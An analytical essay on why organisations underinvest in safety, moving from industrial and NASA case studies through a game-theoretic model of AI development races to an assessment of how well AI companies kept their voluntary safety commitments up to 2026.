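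Repenning and Sterman studied more than a dozen organisations and described how a plant can decline through what they call the capability trap. Managers who need more output press their staff to work harder. Staff first cut their breaks, then skip maintenance, training and documentation. Output rises at once, but the equipment takes months or years to deteriorate. When breakdowns increase, repairs take up the time left for maintenance, which causes further breakdowns.

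Early results keep managers from noticing the neglect. Suppose managers demand six more productive hours a week from each worker. Workers find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping maintenance and training, but they don't tell managers about the skipped work. The managers see all six hours, conclude that the workers had been slacking, and overestimate the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. When output later falls, they apply more pressure. The company also promotes people who rescue late projects and fix broken machines, and those people tend to favor others who do the same.

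Du Pont, the chemical company, was in this position in 1991. Relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, but the plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team of its managers then built a role-playing game in which staff could see the effects of several years of skipped maintenance within hours. Plants that had adopted the team's programme by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Plants with better managers may have adopted the programme sooner, so the programme may not explain the whole difference. Company-wide job cuts later weakened the programme.

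Du Pont stopped neglecting maintenance once it understood that neglect cost more than the work itself, so the trap can be a mistake that managers correct rather than a permanent feature of organisations. Correcting it is much easier with pumps, which fail often enough for a plant to learn from them, than with disasters, because a company may never have one or may not survive its first.

### How deviations become normal

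Sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of NASA's decision to launch the shuttle Challenger popularised the phrase "normalization of deviance" (*How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Columbia Magazine). It begins when a part behaves in a way its designers had ruled out. Engineers analyse the problem, conclude that the system can tolerate it, and approve the next flight. They then judge the next fault against the last one instead of the original design. Because a slightly worse fault looks like a small change from normal, the organisation can come to accept a serious danger without anyone deciding to.

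In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how everyday practice drifts towards the limit of safe operation as managers look for ways to cut costs and workers look for easier ways to do their jobs. A system with several layers of protection usually survives the loss of one, so people may not learn where the limit is until they have crossed it.

Both ideas are easier to apply after an accident than before one. An investigator who knows which fault was fatal can always find the meetings at which people tolerated it. But any complex machine produces anomalies, and an organisation that stopped for all of them would never operate. To be useful in advance, the ideas would have to provide a way to tell which anomalies are dangerous to tolerate.

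### Challenger and Columbia

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when hot gas escaped past a rubber O-ring seal in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in 2003 because foam from its fuel tank had struck and damaged a wing during launch. Seven people died in each accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) found that the two faults had very similar histories.

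| | O-rings before Challenger | Foam before Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | Did not allow for poor sealing | Did not allow for foam strikes |
| Late warning | In January 1985, after three very cold nights, gas eroded the first O-ring and reached the second | In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster |
| Official status | Downgraded from the most critical class, then closed a month before the accident | Logged as an "action" item, not as an in-flight anomaly |
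| Work left undone | Tests of how cold affects the O-rings | Tests of foam striking the front edge of the wing |

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated Challenger, compared these launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan disputes the comparison because someone playing Russian roulette knows the danger. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's finding that apparent rule violations were "completely in accordance with NASA rules".

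Past success was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. NASA completed 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, but a programme with a 2% chance of disaster on each flight would complete 24 in a row about 62% of the time. After Columbia broke up, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, a rate of 1.8%.

The presidential commission, known as the Rogers Commission, found problems beyond the misjudged seal. NASA's rising flight rate had reduced the time for training and left the agency short of spare parts. Managers had required the booster's maker to prove that a launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof that it was safe. Safety staff had been absent from critical discussions. The commission recommended a safety office with "direct authority" throughout the agency, independent of the programmes it oversaw, and a flight rate that matched NASA's resources.

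NASA redesigned the joint and did not fly the shuttle again for 32 months. It moved control of the shuttle programme to its headquarters and created the safety office, but did not give the office the direct authority. Each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director. In the decade before Columbia, the programme's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power, and its workforce fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. NASA also gave more of the work to contractors while cutting the staff who oversaw them. The board found that schedule pressure, a passive safety organisation and too little concern about unexpected faults had all returned by 2003.

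The board's agreement with Vaughan is less independent than it looks, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents, as *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) notes. But the budget figures, staff numbers and reporting lines don't depend on Vaughan's theory, and some of them fit the other mechanisms better. Managers had a fixed date, February 2004, for launching a section of the International Space Station, and no comparable measure of how much safety margin they were using up. They set a deadline for dealing with the foam, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight. This is roughly what one would expect from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. NASA also put off shuttle upgrades to save money, much as a plant in the capability trap puts off maintenance.

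The best evidence for normalisation is that NASA grounded the fleet, sometimes for months, when it found other faults that could clearly destroy a shuttle, such as damaged wiring and cracked parts. It did so under the same tight budget, which general indifference to safety would not explain. NASA had come to classify the foam and O-ring problems, unlike these faults, as routine.

Normalisation can't be the whole explanation, though, because some people never accepted the faults as normal. Engineers objected to launching Challenger in the cold, and others worried about the foam strike while Columbia was still in orbit, but their concerns didn't change the decisions. The Challenger engineers were in a particularly weak position because they had to prove the launch unsafe when nobody had run the tests they needed. According to Warwick, who covered the Columbia report for Flightglobal, the board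 had no confidence that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. It wanted an independent engineering authority instead.

### Reputation, professional norms and employee pressure

Reputation gives a company more to lose, so in Shavell's model it works like additional assets. If the $1 billion company also expected $4 billion of future profits that depended on its reputation, it would spend $18 million on safety instead of nothing. But the amount it can lose is still limited, because once it is bankrupt it has no reputation left to lose. For reputation to encourage safety, customers also need some way to tell a safe company from a lucky one, and a clean record is little help when accidents are rare.

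Caskey and Ozel's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) provides some evidence that outside pressure works when injuries are visible and costly. It reports a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries in three settings: heavily unionised industries, states where injuries raise workers' compensation costs more, and firms with many government contracts. Unions negotiate safety measures and enforce them, and governments often refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. Unionised industries differ from others in many ways, so the union result in particular could have another cause. All three settings also concern injuries to a firm's own workers, and people outside the firm have no union to bargain for them.

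A determined chief executive can sometimes make safety and output support each other. Paul O'Neill made safety the priority at the aluminium company Alcoa and set a target of zero injuries at all 342 of its facilities. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control their production processes closely, and MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) credits this with lower costs and higher quality. Six years later, revenues had tripled. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the two tasks were complements, so C₁₂ was negative. But this is one successful company, described in hindsight, and many other things affect an aluminium producer's revenues. Alcoa could also measure its progress by counting injuries, whereas a company trying to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no equivalent measure.

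Professional norms can make people do safety work that nobody rewards, and they led NASA's engineers to speak up. These norms are less dependable against gradual drift, because engineers learn what is normal partly from their colleagues.

Employees without much authority can change an organisation if managers let them. In 1994 an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer brought Du Pont's maintenance game to an ageing BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, and about 80% of the staff eventually took part. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which would normally have ended the experiment, but the game had prepared managers for it. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998, and safety incidents fell by three-quarters. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known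 how to do this for eight years but thought they had no time.

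## How competition changes what firms spend on safety

NASA tolerated dangerous faults without a rival to beat, so removing competition doesn't make an organisation careful. Competition can still make neglect worse. A company that delays a product to test it may lose customers to one that doesn't, and if both companies expect this, both may test less than either would like. But customers may also abandon a company whose products fail. Which effect is stronger depends on how much time a company saves by cutting safety work and on whether buyers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one.

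### A race that rewards shortcuts

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

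The size of µ determines how much skill matters. If µ is large, the most capable team will usually win and taking shortcuts will gain a team little, but if µ is small, almost any team can win by taking enough risk.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows either team's capability. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. This raises its expected payoff by 0.008, because its AI would succeed about 80% of the time. The cut also makes its AI one percentage point more likely to fail in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain and loss are equal. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff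 is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to full safety.

With n teams that know nobody's capability, each chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
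|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At full enmity, five teams are safer than two only once µ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 7, when the chance of disaster is already below 3%.

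Information about teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take large risks because it is unlikely to win otherwise. When all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, up to full safety. The leader is therefore less careful when its rival is close. The model doesn't cover what happens when teams can check each other's precautions, which could well make them safer.

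The model also has a single race with a single winner. Real AI companies sell one system after another, and several can do good business at once, so they lose less by coming second than a team in the model does. The model is more useful for showing which changes raise or lower the danger than for estimating how large the danger is.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by cutting safety whatever its rivals do, so it has a reason to cut even if it fully trusts them to be careful. In an assurance game, a company prefers to be cautious if its rivals are, and cuts safety only because it expects them to. Companies in an assurance game therefore mainly need to know that their rivals will be careful.

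The two-team race can be either game, depending on the size of the shortcut. Suppose each team must choose between full safety and one fixed cut, and neither knows any capabilities. One team's expected payoffs are:

| Available cut | Both stay safe | Only this team cuts | Only the rival cuts | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 80% safety | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| To 50% safety | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

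The small cut creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a team does better by making it whether or not its rival does. The large cut creates an assurance game. That cut isn't worth making against a careful rival, because the team would probably win the race but would fail half the time.

When teams can choose any safety level, they can reach the large cut through a series of small ones. The best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82. The best reply to 0.82 is 0.70, then 0.62 in reply to that, and so on down to 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet. A promise to avoid flagrant recklessness might therefore be easy to keep at first, but a promise not to make small cuts would need inspection and some penalty.

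*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says cooperation is more likely when the parties trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little by being careful alone, and gain little by being the only one to cut safety spending. With the small cut in the example, a team loses 0.18 by being careful alone and gains 0.04 by being the only one to cut, so the temptation to cut is slight but a careful team has a lot to lose.

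One proposed remedy is to correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that the parties' interests conflict more than they do. This takes little effort and can greatly reduce the risk. In the model of a two-team race with unknown capabilities, halving enmity lowers the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Correcting beliefs wouldn't work on a company that understands its position correctly and still gains by cutting safety spending.

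### Safety technology can speed up the race

Better safety technology also makes shortcuts less dangerous, so teams may take more of them. Armstrong and colleagues don't include this effect, but it is easy to add to the two-team example. Suppose a new technique removes a fifth of the danger from every shortcut, so a team with no precautions fails 80% of the time instead of always. The teams then cut safety to 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 60%.

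| Share of each shortcut's danger removed | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 50% |
| One fifth | 0.25 | 60% |
| One third | 0 | 67% |
| One half | 0 | 50% |
| Three quarters | 0 | 25% |

The risk rises because a team keeps cutting precautions until the expected harm from another shortcut matches the gain, and the technique has reduced that harm. Once a team has no precautions left to cut, further improvements to the technique reduce the risk. In this example, safety research is therefore harmful unless it removes more than half the danger.

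The exact figures depend on the example's assumptions, but the effect probably occurs in practice too. Reinforcement learning from human feedback made models better behaved, but it also helped make ChatGPT possible, which must have intensified the race. This is a reason to combine safety research with some limit on speed rather than to do less research, since a large enough improvement in safety still makes even a reckless race safer.

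### When customers reward safety

Competition can also favour careful firms. Rose, an economist who studied airline safety, notes that a safer airline may pay lower insurance premiums and wages, and may be able to charge higher fares. Passengers, staff and insurers have reasons to penalise a dangerous airline, but the airline usually knows more about its own safety than they do.

An airline's accident record for a single year is weak evidence of how safe it is. Large US airlines had about three accidents per million departures between 1980 and 1986. At that rate, an airline with 300,000 departures a year would have a 41% chance of having no accidents in a year, and one with half the accident rate would have a 64% chance.

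Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested whether an airline's finances affect its safety, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Each airline averaged 1.3 accidents a year, including nonfatal ones that caused serious injury or major aircraft damage. The study related each year's accidents to the previous year's operating margin, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. It also controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, international flights, Alaska's harsh conditions and changes over time.

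Less profitable airlines had more accidents and more incidents (hazardous events that did not become accidents). The link was clearest at small and midsize airlines. This fits the idea that a company short of money spends less on maintenance, training or newer aircraft. But bad management could cause both low profits and accidents, and using the previous year's profits doesn't rule that out.

The study is also only indirect evidence about competition, because competition would reduce safety in this way only if it reduced profits. Rose makes the same point about the deregulation of US airlines and says the results don't support a case for or against deregulation. Federal safety rules applied throughout, so the study can't show how unregulated competition would have affected safety.

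A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link with profits. According to BYU, the university that publicised it, the study found that airlines were safest when their finances were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% an airline's performance was above or below its profit goal, an accident became 7% less likely. This resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were most common at firms that narrowly met their forecasts. It doesn't necessarily contradict Rose, who measured how profitable an airline was, because an airline with low profits can still be close to a modest target.

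Nuclear power provides a more direct test of market incentives. After several US states restructured their electricity markets, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those the utilities kept. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected all reactors equally.

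Safety and electricity output both improved at the reactors that changed hands. Hausman's summary for LSE (2014) lists fewer fires, less radiation exposure for workers, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction. A likely reason is that safety and output were complements, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms. An independent producer loses sales whenever a reactor stops, so preventing malfunctions pays for itself.

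The size of the effect is in doubt. Hausman describes the estimates as noisy because unsafe events are rare. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) re-examined the initiating events, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method, and found a much smaller and less statistically significant effect. Hausman responded to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019). Neither side found the increase in danger that critics of the sales had expected market incentives to cause. However, none of these measures captures the risk of a meltdown, and a precaution that matters only in a meltdown wouldn't help keep a reactor running day to day.

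The two industries suggest that competition helps safety when unsafe operation quickly costs the company money, and harms it when too little money is left for precautions. Competition does some of both in AI. A company whose model deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a good commercial reason to prevent that. But a model that is slightly more likely to help someone make a biological weapon could sell just as well as a safer one until someone used it for that purpose.

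### The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that their companies were caught in a race and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

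The letter asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate slowdown, as thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This let people with quite different opinions sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Danny Sawyer, a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

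*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help because some agreements would raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

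Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The US and Chinese governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

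At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast companies could use AI to improve AI. He still rejected a pause, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic also announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

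*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. According to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies share a limit on how far AI could exceed human intelligence and raise it only after proving their safeguards.

### Willingness or cheap talk

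These statements fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma in one respect, because the companies say they would prefer to slow down if the others did. Such companies would need embedded evaluators to learn whether their rivals were being careful. But Amodei also wants a law. Regulation would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", according to the September essay, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. That reasoning assumes that at least some developers would gain by racing ahead while the others slowed, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

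A company that says authoritarian states such as China must not win has high enmity towards them, and in the race model high enmity leads to large cuts in safety. Companies that trust one another at home may therefore still refuse to slow down because of a rival abroad.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that can be made without giving anything up and that nobody can enforce. Such statements can be enough to get companies to slow down in an assurance game, because each company wants to slow down if it believes its rivals will. They help little in a prisoner's dilemma, where even a company that secretly plans to race benefits if its rivals slow down.

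Most of what the companies said in September required little of them. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that none had named a model it would delay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released stronger models that month. The offer to admit evaluators was riskier, since outsiders might find something embarrassing. But the companies didn't provide the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property, according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

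Anthropic's six-week training delay is better evidence that a firm is willing to slow down for safety. Anthropic did not wait for a law or for its rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but if investors were rewarding the delay, the company sacrificed less than it seemed to. That would also suggest that investors sometimes reward caution. Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring, which the November essay calls part of a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice, those companies become more interested in the practice. Amodei has an obvious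 interest in believing this, and the essay gives no figures.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves. In a post quoted by Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he argued that they need nobody's permission because they dominate frontier AI and say their lead is growing. The race model partly supports this, because a leader far ahead of its nearest rival can take full safety precautions and still stay ahead. But Anthropic and OpenAI are each other's nearest rivals, so a large lead over everyone else would help only if both slowed down together.

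Antitrust law could hinder an agreement between labs to pause, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Felstead's earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny could also discourage joint safety testing and information sharing. Sacks calls the antitrust argument an excuse for forming a cartel. Still, each company could delay its own models, as Anthropic did, without making an agreement with a competitor.

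### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks's more serious accusation is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Audits and risk assessments are largely fixed costs. If they cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $10 million in revenue would spend all of it. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) compares the proposals with US airline regulation, under which the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years.

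Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Amodei named METR as a suitable evaluator, but The American Conservative says that METR receives some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. These ties are a good reason to let someone other than the developers choose and pay the evaluators, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

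Townhall complained that Amodei's September essay ignored product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits would. That criticism is much weaker now, because the November essay says that new rules should not reduce existing liability and that a company that follows them should still be liable for harm it carelessly causes. Someone seeking only protection from lawsuits would have asked for less liability.

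The proposals could be right about the danger and still be commercially motivated. Karpf (2026), a critic of Amodei, agrees in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the company that is winning it decide how fast everyone should go. In the race model, driving out competitors would reduce the danger. With full enmity and unknown capabilities, going from five teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 80% to 50%. But the model leaves out customers, who would have fewer products to choose from and would probably pay more for them.

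A law could reduce this problem by exempting small developers, or by having the government pay for their audits. An exemption based on company size would be risky if small companies could also build dangerous models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. An exemption based on what a model can do would be safer, but the government would need a reliable way to test small companies' models before deciding which ones to exempt.

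## What AI companies promised and what they delivered

The credibility of the recent offers to slow down depends partly on how AI companies have treated their earlier promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

### The White House commitments

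The companies promised to red-team their own models, which means attacking them to find dangerous faults, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and help with problems such as climate change.

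The July version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A signatory whose models never surpassed GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could therefore keep releasing models without having to red-team any of them. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. No other company scored above 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%.

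The weakest area was the security of model weights, where 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give this average as 22.9%, but it can't exceed 21%, because only five companies scored at all and none scored above two-thirds.) The second-weakest area was rewards for outsiders who find flaws, with an average of 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly arranged to share non-public information with the government. All 16 companies had reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them market the models.

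A zero in this study means the researchers found no public evidence, which the companies had promised to publish only under the commitment on public reporting. A company with excellent security could score zero because it kept the details secret from thieves. But some scores are too generous. Companies that make no audio or image models passed the labelling questions automatically, and Meta earned the point for protecting children through a partnership with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

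These two distortions roughly cancel out. Leaving out the security questions would raise the average from 53% to about 57%, and leaving out the labelling questions would lower it to about 47%. With both sets left out, the average would be about 51%. Secrecy about security therefore can't explain most of the shortfall, though companies may also have kept quiet about other work.

MIT Technology Review had earlier avoided part of the problem by asking the first seven signatories directly what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming and labelling but less on sharing information, fault-finding by outsiders and public reporting. These gaps were much the same, even though the companies had a chance to describe unpublished work.

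Neither check shows how the commitments changed companies' behavior. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their higher average may therefore reflect things they would have done anyway.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI made a more specific promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company gave a team named Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, four years to solve the problem.

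*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for more in between, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. Most of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost influence once Altman returned. One said the problem had existed from the start.

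Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that their team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Ten months after making the pledge, OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work.

*OpenAI #16*, by thezvi, cites an April 2026 New Yorker report in which four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it received only 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this came from the oldest and worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for profitable work, which the company disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly answered that the commitment had never been realistic.

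These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom told Kahn they feared losing their jobs or shares. But the accounts are consistent with one another and with what Leike wrote under his own name, and OpenAI has published no figure that contradicts them.

Whether 1–2% broke the promise depends on what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that OpenAI never explained to the team how to calculate the 20%, and offered several possible readings:

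| Reading of the pledge | Share of the July 2023 compute due in the first year | Would 1–2% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of the four years | 20% | No |
| 5% a year for four years | 5% | No |
| 1–2% a year at first, and most of it in the fourth year | 1–2% | Yes |

The reported 1–2% is a share of OpenAI's total compute, which was growing, so it would be a larger share of the July 2023 amount. But even if the total had doubled by the time the team closed, 2% of it would have been only 4% of the July 2023 amount. That allocation would be consistent with the announcement only if OpenAI could put off providing nearly all the promised compute until 2026 or 2027, and few people would have read the announcement that way.

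OpenAI did not comment to Kahn. In Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI*, sent in the summer of 2024, five US senators asked whether the company still meant to honour the pledge, and requested the actual percentage only if the answer was no. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), so it didn't have to give a number. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company", as NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports.

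The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. If that existing work now counts towards the 20%, OpenAI fell far short of it with the team it had set up for the purpose, then changed the promise to include work it would have done anyway.

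OpenAI can still keep the literal pledge, which runs until July 2027, with only about 2% of its current compute, a much smaller share than the pledge seemed to promise. But the research would come late, and in Gan's model safety research protects more when it is done early.

### Safety frameworks after Seoul

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Each company would set thresholds for severe risk and explain what it would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or release the model.

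Several companies finished their frameworks just in time. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote from Paris during the summit, lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs. xAI's framework was a draft, and the company published the final version in August, about three months after its own deadline.

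By June 2026, two signatories, Mistral in France and Z.ai in China, had still not published a safety framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Their frameworks were 16 months overdue, and writing one costs very little compared with training a model, so this is as clear a missed commitment as any on record. Two other Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, have no framework either, but they never signed.

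It is easier to check that a safety framework exists than to tell whether it would stop a dangerous release. The expert reviewers who graded companies for the index doubted that most would. They found few numerical thresholds, and without these, outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed a limit. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind has not made clear who could halt a release against its executives' wishes, and xAI's framework does not define who has the authority to decide. The reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed, partly because it provides for outside checks on whether the company follows its own procedures.

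Most of the well-known signatories kept their promise to publish frameworks, but some may have kept the larger promise, to manage severe risks, only formally. Wildeford argues that the frameworks still matter because courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do, so a practice that spreads through voluntary frameworks can become the standard in a lawsuit. A framework without measurable commitments would be less useful for this, since a court would have little to compare the company's conduct with.

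In April 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The clause requires OpenAI to confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions make the clause narrower than most criticism suggests. But OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen the rules everywhere, which is the ratchet that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

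In March 2025 Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public with the label "experimental", and it published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, while Google maintained that it was meeting them. The signatories had promised to be open about how they handle risk, but neither the Seoul nor the White House commitments said how soon they had to report on a new model. Google can therefore argue that it kept to the wording, but the delay is harder to defend given the purpose of the commitments, because a report published after the public has started using a model comes too late to help anyone object to its release.

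### The 2026 safety index

For the Summer 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies, sorted it under 37 indicators, and gave it to seven outside experts. Each expert graded the areas closest to their field. The institute averaged the grades, and the highest overall grade was a C+.

| Company | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
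|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
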